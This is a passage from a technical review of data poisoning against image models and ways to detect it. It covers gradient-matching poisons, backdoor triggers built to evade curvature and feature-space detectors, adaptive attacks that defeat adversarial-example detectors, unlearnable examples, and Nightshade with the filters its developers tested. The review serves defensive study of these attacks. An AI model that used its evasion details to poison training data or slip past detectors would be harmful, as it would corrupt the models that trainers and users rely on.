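The fraction is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the otter's. In a network with two weights, the otter's gradient might be (3, 4), and two poisons might have gradients (5, −1) and (−2, 5). Neither points in the same direction as the otter's, but they add up to (3, 4). The poisoned photographs therefore need not share a pattern.

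The poisoned images also do not need features that resemble an otter's. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope depend on that resemblance, which training can undo. When Geiping and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials, Bullseye Polytope in 3.75%, and gradient matching in 90%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with pixel changes limited to 8 levels and one poisoned image in 2,000.

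Geiping and colleagues then tried to filter out the poisons by looking for outliers in feature space. They had poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, compared with about 200 if the images had been chosen at random. They conclude that poisoned images are distributed like clean ones.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They plotted each image's distance to the average of its class and to the target, and neither distance would reveal a small shift in another direction. Han and colleagues' SAGE later used two verified examples to find nearly all the gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10. The poisons must therefore have something in common in the features that SAGE uses, even though they are not outliers in an ordinary network.

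### Voting among neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes comparing each training image's label with the labels of its k nearest images in feature space. The defence removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours. This test needs neither a shared shift nor a group of outliers.

The test suits feature collision well because a poisoned frog whose features lie among those of airplanes is still labelled "frog", while most of its neighbours are labelled "airplane". The number of neighbours, k, must be more than twice the number of poisons, or the poisons could outnumber the airplanes among those neighbours. If k is too large, the neighbours include images from other classes and the defence starts to remove clean images. The researchers recommend a k of between one and two times the number of images in a class.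 If the target's class is much smaller than the others, they suggest duplicating its images first so that enough of the neighbours come from that class.

On CIFAR-10, the defence removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. In a full training set, 0.6% is about 300 clean images, while each attack used only 50 poisons. The defence also removed all 510 poisons made by the convex polytope attack, in which several poisons surround the target. That test used fine-tuning sets of 500 images, and the defence removed 4.3% of the clean ones. The networks that supplied the features were first trained only on clean data, which helped the defence because the poisons had not yet influenced the features.

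A poison whose features stay within its own class passes the vote, which explains why a defence of this kind found so few gradient-matching poisons in the tests by Han and colleagues. The paper that proposed the defence acknowledges that the defence may work less well when poisons do not cluster near another class.

### Perturbations made of natural patterns

A detector that looks for patterns absent from clean images can miss perturbations that contain no such patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such perturbations exist. They argue that photographs contain many faint patterns that people do not notice but that help a network recognise what is in them.

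Suppose a classifier must choose between two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even after an attacker perturbs every image in the most damaging way the budget allows. A useful pattern that is not robust helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can use a small perturbation to reverse which class it indicates.

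In their main experiment, the researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the resulting images looked like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new network trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of clean test images, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals. It could not have learned this from arbitrary noise, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in clean images.

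A second version is more convincing despite its lower score, because a little information about the visible content might have leaked into the random labels in the first. In the second version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one. For example, every cat might be perturbed towards "dog" and labelled "dog". A network that relied on visible shapes would call clean cats dogs and get nearly every test image wrong. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

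An airplane-like perturbation on a frog image may contain only patterns that real airplanes also contain. The whole image is still unusual, because frogs rarely have those patterns, at least at that strength. A detector could look for this combination, but it would need to know how much of each pattern clean frog images normally contain. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every perturbation works this way, and they cite another researcher's adversarial examples that contain no such useful patterns.

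An attacker can also use a visible trigger whose features resemble those of the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests its detector against triggers cut from a picture of a dog's face when the target class is "dog".

### The near-clone regime

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, February 2026) argues that an effective backdoor can leave almost no trace in *input space*, the space of pixel values. The paper considers a test that finds the direction in which a trained model's error curves most sharply as the pixels change. If the model has learned a strong trigger, that direction may look like the trigger.

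His theory uses kernel ridge regression, which he treats as an exact model of very wide networks. It predicts with a weighted vote of the training images:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i)

Here k measures the similarity of two images, and training sets the weights α_i. Suppose m of the n training images are poisons, all nearly identical to some image z, and that they dominate the prediction for a test image x₀ that carries the trigger. The poison then changes the prediction by

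Δf = k(x₀, z) · S, with S = m / (nλ + k(z, z) m)

where λ limits the size of the weights. The effect grows in proportion to the number of poisons at first and then levels off.

A common choice for the similarity is k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between the two images and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. The poison then adds a curvature of

(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

If S and ℓ are both 1, the poisons have an effect of 0.61 on a test image at distance 1 and add a curvature of 0.37. At distance 0.1, the effect rises to 0.995 and the added curvature falls to 0.01. The poisons raise the model's prediction along a bell-shaped curve. An image near the peak gets almost the full increase, and the slope there is almost zero. Granziol calls this the *near-clone regime*.

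The theory requires the near-clones, which are the triggered test image and the poisoned training images, to resemble each other, but neither has to resemble clean images. The paper describes these attacks as "provably invisible to spectral detection methods", but its proof covers only curvature in input space, not detectors such as SPECTRE that examine groups of feature vectors. Even for curvature, the formula omits a second term that depends on the model's remaining error. At the top of the hill, that term is the same in every direction, so it would not reveal the trigger. A linear model has no hill, and the trace grows with the square of the effect.

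In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack started to work at poison fractions too low for the direction of greatest curvature to resemble the trigger. At some higher fractions, the resemblance disappeared while the attack kept working. In several of these cases on CIFAR-10, the trigger more closely resembled the direction with the second- or third-greatest curvature, so a test that checked only the first direction would have missed it.

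### Where the poisoned features went

Granziol also measured the features of a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison. The trigger was a small bright L, and the false label was "airplane". Adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes moved each class's average features closer to the airplane average, from between 5.1 and 6.2 units away to between 1.1 and 1.8. The triggered images also clustered more tightly than clean images of their original classes.

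The corresponding plot of pixel values shows no difference between clean and poisoned images, but it includes only the two directions in which the images vary most. A program that checked for a bright L would still find one in every poisoned image.

Given these measurements, the poisoned images may still have been distinguishable from airplanes in feature space. Adding the trigger to real airplanes moved their average by 1.9 units and cut their spread from 2.2 to 0.9, so the trigger did more than make images look like airplanes. A group detector might find a tight cluster slightly off-centre, but Granziol did not test such a detector.

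The neighbour vote could easily fail here. In the poisoned network's features, a poisoned frog labelled "airplane" probably has mostly airplanes and other poisoned images around it, so the vote would match its false label. In the features of a network trained on clean data, the same image would probably still lie among the frogs, and the vote would be "frog". A trainer who has such a network can therefore catch mislabelled poisons whose features look normal in the poisoned network.

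### Does concealment weaken the attack?

Defenders can argue that a poison has to change the network to work, so hiding it must weaken it. Qi and colleagues tested this for the blended trigger by adding more triggered images with correct labels.

| Concealment | Success without a detector | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied triggers only | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
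| Moderate | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Stronger | 74.1 | 0 | 78.2 |
| Strongest | 56.5 | 0 | 62.8 |

When there was no detector, concealment weakened the attack by amounts that varied widely between settings. Concealing the blended trigger lowered success by 32 points on the ImageNet classes but by only 4 on traffic signs, and concealing the patches on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about 1. Against SPECTRE, however, the attacker did far better with even the strongest concealment than with varied triggers alone.

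*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives another reason to expect concealment to fail. It tests a defence against an attack that optimises poisoned images to have features close to those of clean ones. The defence makes a network learn poisoned and clean images in separate branches, and it cut the attack's success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper argues that the similarity depends on the attacker's own training objective and does not carry over when someone else trains the network. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of retraining from that of the defence.

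Other studies assume that stronger attacks are easier to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, which leaves out an attacker who accepts a weaker trigger that works half the time. It is also unmeasured how much strength an attack loses when it uses more varied poisons to evade SAGE. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned image-text pairs, examines the link between strength and detectability directly by comparing the features of weak, intermediate and strong versions of the same attacks.

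## Testing single images for adversarial and unlearnable perturbations

The detectors in the last two sections compare an image with others in the training set. Other detectors use a trained network to test whether a single image has been deliberately perturbed. They were designed mainly to catch evasion attacks, but a trainer could also use them to screen a training set, because some poisons, such as the feature-collision frogs, are adversarial examples for a network trained on clean data.

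### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed making an image slightly coarser and checking whether the network's prediction changes. The network should still classify a clean image of a frog as a frog, but a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may stop working. They coarsened colour images in three ways: cutting the number of brightness levels from 256 to 32, replacing each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 patch, and averaging similar patches from different parts of the image.

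The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If the network gives an image a 90% probability of being an airplane and 10% of being a frog, but gives the smoothed version 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector takes the highest score from the three operations and flags the image if it exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, and at most 5% of the clean calibration images exceeded it.

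On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 85% of successful adversarial examples from eleven attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.9%. On ImageNet, it detected 86% of those from nine attacks, with a false positive rate of 8.3%. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the method caught at least 98% of the examples from one family of strong attacks that make very small changes, and 77% from DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest effective change. It caught only 21% from a basic one-step attack and 55% from a version that repeats that step. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cruder attacks escape detection because they make larger changes, which mild coarsening does not remove.

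They used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. With no limit on how much the attacker could change an image, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, but many of the digits became unrecognisable. With a commonly used limit, it succeeded 1% of the time. This was encouraging, but results on MNIST turned out to be a poor guide to results on photographs.

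### Ten detectors re-examined

A month later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. It considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its exact settings, and attackers who knew everything about it. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors.

An attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. Carlini and Wagner added the detector's score to the goal of that search, so that the perturbation also had to evade the detector. This usually required only a slightly larger change. For a detector that reads a network's inner layers, the perturbations became 34% larger but were still invisible.

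Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even when the attacker did not know about them, because their inventors had tested them on weak attacks. The inner-layer detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

One detector worked on MNIST only because typical attacks slightly brightened the images' border pixels, which are almost always exactly black. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the same method found no difference between original and altered images. Another detector measured how typical an image's features were of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

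The detector that was hardest to evade switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it on CIFAR-10, it still detected 60% of the altered images. After they rewrote the attack's objective, it detected only 2%, so the first attempt alone would have made the detector look fairly good.

### The noise test

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) tests images by adding random noise to them. The method relies on the contrast described earlier, that a network hardly reacts to random noise but reacts strongly to a perturbation computed for it. An adversarial image also lies very close to its original. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8, that distance was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. The paper found that the network gives the wrong answer only in a narrow cone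 around the attacker's direction, surrounded by the original class. Adding noise therefore tends to move the network's output back towards the original class.

Let f_y(x) be the network's raw score for class y, before it converts the scores into probabilities. If y is the predicted class and z is another class, the test measures

g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

averaged over many samples of noise η. It then subtracts the average for clean images with the same pair of classes and divides by their standard deviation. If the result for any z exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image, and z is probably its true class.

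Suppose a perturbed frog scores 9 for airplane and 6 for frog, and adding noise changes the average scores to 8 and 7. The frog score minus the airplane score rises from −3 to −1, so g is 2. If g averages 0.2 for clean airplanes, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the perturbed frog's g is 3.6 standard deviations above that average.

On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On ImageNet, it detected at least 99.6% with every network tried. Roth and colleagues also evaluated it against an attacker who knew about the test and looked for perturbations that would still work under noise. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the test.

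Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) showed in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that an attack could evade a test that compares a model's outputs for an image with and without added noise. Their perturbed images produced outputs like those of ordinary images in both cases. The attack reduced the test's detection rate from over 96% to at most 2.2%, which is below its 5% false positive rate on clean images.

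A detector retrained on the new images caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after the attacker adapted again. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the noise test relied on a side effect of the usual attacks. A network can classify images well without this side effect, so an attacker can remove it and still fool the network.

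### From detecting to classifying

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good detector can be converted into a *robust* classifier, one that still gives the right answer when someone perturbs the image. This is a general reason to doubt such detectors, which many researchers had turned to because detection seemed easier than robust classification.

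In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε for a clean image if it classifies that image correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the correct class or rejects. To turn it into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image, which someone may have perturbed by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the image, use its answer.
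2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search must succeed because the clean original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the detector accepts it, the answer is correct. A detector that is robust to changes of 8 levels therefore gives a classifier that is robust to changes of 4, with an error rate that is no higher.

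The second step is too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, it can take nine values, so there may be about 10^2,931 images to search. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical classifier, and it does not prove that detection is impossible. It matters because the conversion needs no extra training data. Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power. If so, a detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is suspicious, even if that classifier would be too slow to use. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help.

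A classifier can also be converted into a detector. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, rejecting every image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship well. On CIFAR-10, a detector with such guarantees reached 37% accuracy against changes of 8 levels, and a classifier with such guarantees reached 39% against changes of 4 levels.

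Tramèr then checked 14 published detectors. For one from 2021, he subtracted 5% for ordinary errors, 19% for missed attacks and 20% for false positives, which left a robust accuracy of at least 56% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2. The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. Feature squeezing was one of the 12, with an implied 67% on ImageNet, where the best classifier had 54%. The noise test was not, because its results implied 66% where the best classifier already had 79%. Its claim was therefore plausible, but Hosseini and colleagues had already defeated it.

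### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers pay more attention to attackers who know about the detector. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) accepts that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything about the system. It asks researchers to attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector does not look strong only because the attack was weak. *GraphRectify* (2026) includes attacks on the classifier and detector together, and *USAD* (2026) gives its attacker full access to both.

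*GeoDetect* (2026) compares an image's position in feature space with those of a batch of clean images. In one of its tests, the attacker knows the method but not which clean images the detector will use. This assumption is realistic if the trainer keeps those images private, but the secrecy may not help much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a similar detector on MNIST, an attacker who had a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

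Other researchers test whether a detector can recognise attacks it was not trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one attack and reports that it still worked well on four others. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains small classifiers on 51 measurements of each image's frequencies, edges and textures, much as steganalysis does. Such tests are useful to a trainer who expects poisoners to use standard software. But none of the four unseen attacks was designed to evade the detector, so good results on them do not answer Tramèr's objection.

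A detector's precision also depends on the share of altered images in the test set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2% and tests on equal numbers of clean and altered images. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of altered images would have a precision of about 98% on such a set, but only about 31% in a collection with 1% altered images.

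A trainer can choose a detector after poisoners have published their images, an advantage that the operator of a finished classifier lacks. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, make this point about people who perturb their photographs for protection, whose published images cannot change and so must withstand every method invented later.

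Tramèr's theorem also doesn't cover many poisons. His detector is allowed to accept a perturbed image if it classifies the image correctly, and a network trained on clean data may classify a clean-label poison correctly. Such a poison does its damage during training, so its perturbation doesn't have to fool a network that is already trained.

### Unlearnable examples as shortcuts

Unlearnable examples, such as those Huang and colleagues made from CIFAR-10, are training images perturbed so that a network learns little of use from them. Researchers have since found several other ways to make them. Some methods minimise the network's error on the training images and others maximise it, but both kinds make the trained network perform poorly.

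Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what these methods have in common. They fitted a linear model to the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its photograph. A linear model computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It correctly classified 100% of the perturbations from four methods and 91.5% from a fifth. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of model reached only 49.9%. Data that a linear model can classify perfectly are called *linearly separable*.

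This suggests that the perturbations work as *shortcuts*. A network trained on images with a faint pattern on every frog may learn to recognise the pattern instead of the frog, and then fail on clean images of frogs. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues generated simple separable patterns without optimising them against any network. These did as much damage as the existing attacks. Generating them for ImageNet took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods.

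### Detecting an unlearnable dataset

A trainer has only the perturbed photographs, not the separate perturbations. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) showed that the photographs themselves often become linearly separable. They added random patterns of +8 and −8 to the CIFAR-10 images, one pattern per class. A linear model with these patterns as its weights correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images. The reason is the same as in the projection example. Each pattern shifts an image by 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 levels along the pattern's direction, while clean CIFAR-10 images typically vary by only about 63 levels along a random direction.

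They also proved that random patterns make a dataset separable with high probability if the images are large enough. For 50,000 images in ten classes and a budget of 8, the guarantee applies only to images of about 290 by 290 pixels or larger, so the evidence for CIFAR-10 is experimental.

Zhu and colleagues propose two tests. In the first, the trainer fits a linear model or a small two-layer network to the suspect set and flags the set if the model classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly. In the second, the trainer shifts the brightness of every training image by half the full range, trains an ordinary network, and measures its accuracy on held-out images without the shift. A network trained on darkened photographs recognises normal ones poorly, but it can still classify them by a planted pattern. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

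| Training set | Linear model | Two-layer network | Network trained on darkened images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5 | 57.3 | 49.1 |
| Random pattern for each class | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| Error-maximising | 82.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising, made to resist defences | 78.5 | 99.4 | 99.1 |

Lowering the perturbation budget does not hide these perturbations well. With pixel changes of a single level, a linear model still fitted 76.6% of the images with error-minimising perturbations. A one-level change is far smaller than the noise in most photographs, but the pattern recurs throughout the class.

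The tests can flag a dataset but cannot identify which images were altered. They also need a large share of the images to be altered. The darkening test detected all five attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried when at least 60% of the images were altered. At 40%, it detected only two, both barely above the threshold. The lack of false alarms at the 70% threshold is weak evidence, because there were only three clean datasets. The first test would wrongly flag clean MNIST, because a linear model classifies roughly nine in ten of its digits correctly.

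When every image in a class carries the same pattern, a trainer may be able to find the individual images too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that averaging the images of a class can reveal the pattern. The trainer could then measure each image's component along that direction, which is normally unavailable to a single-image detector. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the patterns to repair the images instead. They fitted a linear model, removed from every image the directions the model had learned, and trained a new network. For one dataset with a random pattern for each class, this raised accuracy from 10% to 90%.

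### A shortcut that is not linear

Unlearnable perturbations are often, but not always, linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in *autoregressive* perturbations, in which a fixed rule computes each value from its neighbours. A linear model fitted 39.6% of these perturbations and 53.9% of clean images, yet a network trained on the perturbed images scored 13.8% on clean ones. Removing the linear directions did not help.

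A simple two-layer convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, can still separate autoregressive perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that effective perturbations need to be simple, though not necessarily linear. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, networks kept over 90% accuracy on images with autoregressive perturbations after a large brightness shift, so the darkening test may detect these perturbations when a linear model doesn't.

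"Unlearnable" is too strong. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on datasets with unlearnable perturbations and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean images. One network reached 70% accuracy, compared with 36% for a network whose other layers had random weights, so its features already contained useful information. Some other datasets yielded little or no gain.

Newer work has not settled why these perturbations succeed. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) observes that they fail when a network learns several tasks at once, which is hard to account for with existing explanations. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) returns to the linear explanation and makes unlearnable images using only linear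 classifiers. Its perturbations are meant to be easy for a linear model to match with labels, so a test like that of Zhu and colleagues should have a good chance of finding them.

### Why shortcuts are easier to find

An unlearnable perturbation works only if a network learns a simple pattern from many images before it learns to recognise their content. The trainer can test for this by training a smaller network on the same images and checking whether it learns suspiciously fast. An adversarial perturbation targets a network that is already trained, so it doesn't need to form a simple pattern across many images. It has to work only once, it can differ from image to image, and the attacker can keep revising it until it gets past a known detector.

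The designer of an unlearnable dataset can also revise the perturbations, but making them harder to learn tends to make them less harmful. Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied strong random crops and colour changes during training. The two-layer network then fitted error-minimising images no better than clean ones, so the test failed, but the shortcut also lost most of its effect. An ordinary network trained with these changes scored 75.6% on clean images, up from 10.1%. Adding noise designed to confuse the two-layer network raised the score to 88.0%.

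Some adversarial examples also work as unlearnable examples, and the ones that Yu and colleagues tested were almost perfectly separable. But *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that adversarial examples from a standard 20-step attack do not spoil training in this way, so a perturbation can fool a trained network without creating a shortcut.

The trainer's advantage shrinks as the share of altered images falls. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that unlearnable examples work only if all the training data are altered. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), however, adding unlearnable images to the clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered a network's score from 91.2% to 69.7%. If half of the images in such a mixture were altered, that share would fall between the 60% that the darkening test reliably flagged and the 40% that it mostly missed. Targeted poisons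 such as gradient matching usually make up 1% of the data or less, so they would barely change a linear model's accuracy on the whole training set.

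## Detecting images altered by Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. Shawn Shan, Jenna Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented Glaze in August 2023, and the same laboratory released Nightshade soon afterwards. By June 2025, people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, so a trainer who collects pictures from the web is probably more likely to encounter their perturbations than those of any attack described so far. The trainer also has the unusual advantage of being able to download the programs and make as many altered pictures as they like to study.

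### How the two programs work

Glaze and Nightshade both target text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to generate a picture from a written prompt. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, first convert each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called its features, and do most of their learning on those lists. Both programs change a picture's pixels to alter its features.

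Glaze protects an artist's style. To imitate a style, people usually take a finished model and train it further on 10 to 20 of the artist's works. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how Glaze interferes with this:

1. It computes the style features of the artwork and compares them with those of artists whose work is in the public domain.
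2. It picks a target style at a moderate distance. A very similar style would offer little protection, and a very different one would leave visible marks.
3. A style-transfer model repaints the artwork in the target style, keeping most of the composition and colours.
4. Glaze perturbs the original so that its features move towards those of the repainted version, within a visibility limit that the user sets.

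In an example from Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, a model trained on a charcoal portrait receives features like those of a Jackson Pollock painting.

Nightshade attacks a concept instead of a style. Suppose an artist wants prompts for a dog to produce cats. Nightshade starts from a collection of captioned dog pictures, ranks the captions by how close their meaning is to the word "dog", and draws at random from the top 5,000. The random draw stops a trainer from repeating the selection. Nightshade then asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times and pairs each dog picture x with one of the resulting cats, a. For each pair, it searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

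‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here F gives a picture's features, and LPIPS estimates how different the altered picture looks from the original. The second term is zero until that difference exceeds the budget p (0.07 in the experiments), and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The search takes 500 rounds, or about a minute and a half per picture on one graphics card.

The formula closely resembles the one for feature collision, but it matches each poisoned dog image to a different cat image. The budget limits LPIPS, which measures change across the whole image, so a few pixels may change by far more than a per-pixel cap of 8 levels out of 255 would allow.

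### Why 50 pictures can be enough

Image generators have enormous training sets, but only a small share of the pictures show any one thing. *Nightshade* examined LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures. The word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions, or 0.104% if related words are counted. For more than 92% of nouns, the share is below 0.2% even counting related words. An attacker who wants to change one concept only has to outweigh the clean pictures of that concept, not the whole collection.

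Poisoned images can also have more influence than clean ones. Clean photographs of cars differ in angle, background and caption, so the changes they make to the model's weights partly cancel. Nightshade's poisoned car images all have features close to those of a standard generated image of a cow, so their effects add up.

In the main experiments, the researchers continued training finished models, including SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, on 100,000 new captioned pictures plus poisoned images. They first tried a simple attack that paired captions about cars with ordinary pictures of cows, which had a weak effect on SDXL with 500 poisoned images and an obvious effect with 1,000. Images made with Glaze's method worked about as well as these mislabelled pictures, and a successful attack needed 800 of them. With Nightshade, 50 poisoned images were likely to make SDXL produce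 a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. Across all the concepts and models tested, 50 Nightshade images gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. A success was any generated picture that a classifier assigned to the wrong concept, which happened less than 8% of the time with unpoisoned models.

The figure of 50 depends on the size of the update. If fewer than 0.2% of 100,000 new pictures relate to a concept, there are fewer than 200 new clean pictures to offset the poison. The models had already learned each concept from nearly a million earlier pictures on average, but these offered little protection. In models trained from scratch, a successful attack needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 related clean ones, a ratio the researchers tested with up to 100,000 clean pictures. At that rate, poisoning "dragon" in all of LAION-Aesthetic would take about 12,500 pictures,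 which is feasible for a large group of artists who agree on a target but much harder for one person.

Training a different model from the one the attacker used to make the poisoned images gives little protection. Nightshade succeeded at least 72% of the time in every pairing of four models, with 200 poisoned images in each test.

### The filters that Nightshade's developers tried

*Nightshade* also tested whether a trainer could filter out the poisons, using 300 for each concept. The table gives the results in per cent.

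| Filter | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 47 | 10 | 73 |
| Image-text alignment | 47 | 10 | 63 |
| Image-text alignment, against simple mislabelled poisons | 89 | 10 | 91 |
| Unusual gradients | below 32 | 10 | not given |

The high-loss filter removes images on which a clean model makes unusually large errors. Poisoned images tend to cause such errors, but so do many ordinary web images, because they are so varied. The filter catches poisoned images almost five times as often as random selection would, but it misses 159 of the 300. That is more than the attack needs, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%.

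An alignment filter uses a separate model to score how well each caption fits its picture. It works well against mislabeled pictures, such as a cow captioned as a car, but it lowered the success rate of the Nightshade attack by less than 4%. A Nightshade picture of a car still looks like a car to people, and apparently to the alignment model too. The researchers suggest that alignment models rely on high-level features that match words, while image generators also need fine detail to rebuild pictures, so a perturbation designed for one has little effect on the other.

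A filter would need to detect more than 83% of the 300 poisoned images to leave fewer than 50. Combining the two filters would not achieve this. If their errors were independent, about 84 poisoned images would pass both, and the trainer would lose 19% of the clean images.

The filters' precision would be lower in practice. With these detection and false positive rates, a precision of 73% is possible only if more than a third of the tested pictures were poisoned, and 63% only if about a quarter were. In an update of 100,000 clean pictures and 300 poisoned ones, either filter would flag about 141 poisoned pictures and 10,000 clean ones, a precision of 1.4%.

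The researchers also considered what they call frequency analysis, which looks for sudden increases in how often each concept appears. They drew two random samples of 500,000 images from the same collection, repeated this ten times, and found that the frequencies of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% on average. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the attacked concepts. A 30% threshold would therefore do worse than guessing, because it would flag fewer than one in ten attacked concepts and about one in five untouched ones.

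Replacing all the captions also failed, reducing the attack's success rate by less than 6%. A captioning model usually described a poisoned image of a dog correctly as a dog, which is the pairing that the attack needs.

These tests don't include a check that uses the same kind of features that Nightshade alters. In such a check, a picture captioned "dog" whose features lie among those of cats should stand out, much as a feature-collision frog does when a detector compares it with its neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that a specially trained alignment model might work better than the standard one, and leave this to future work.

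A trainer who misses the poisoned images will probably notice their effect, since testing a few prompts after an update can show that the model now draws cows when asked for cars. The damage also extends to related prompts, as poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky". Training on more clean data does little to repair the model. One poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones. But the trainer can go back to the earlier model and inspect the new pictures of cars, which may number only a few hundred.

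### LightShed

None of these filters learned from labelled examples of Nightshade pictures, although a trainer can easily make some. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector from such examples. It works in four steps:

1. **Make pairs.** The trainer runs the public programs on clean pictures. Subtracting each clean picture from its altered version gives the exact perturbation.
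2. **Learn to reconstruct the perturbation.** An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version, trains on clean and altered pictures. For an altered picture of a dog, its output should contain the perturbation without the dog. For a clean picture, it should be nearly blank.
3. **Measure the entropy of the output.** If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture.
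4. **Subtract.** LightShed removes the reconstructed perturbation from the picture, which leaves an approximation of the original.

Entropy here measures how varied the values in the output are. If p_k is the share of pixels with value k, the entropy in bits is

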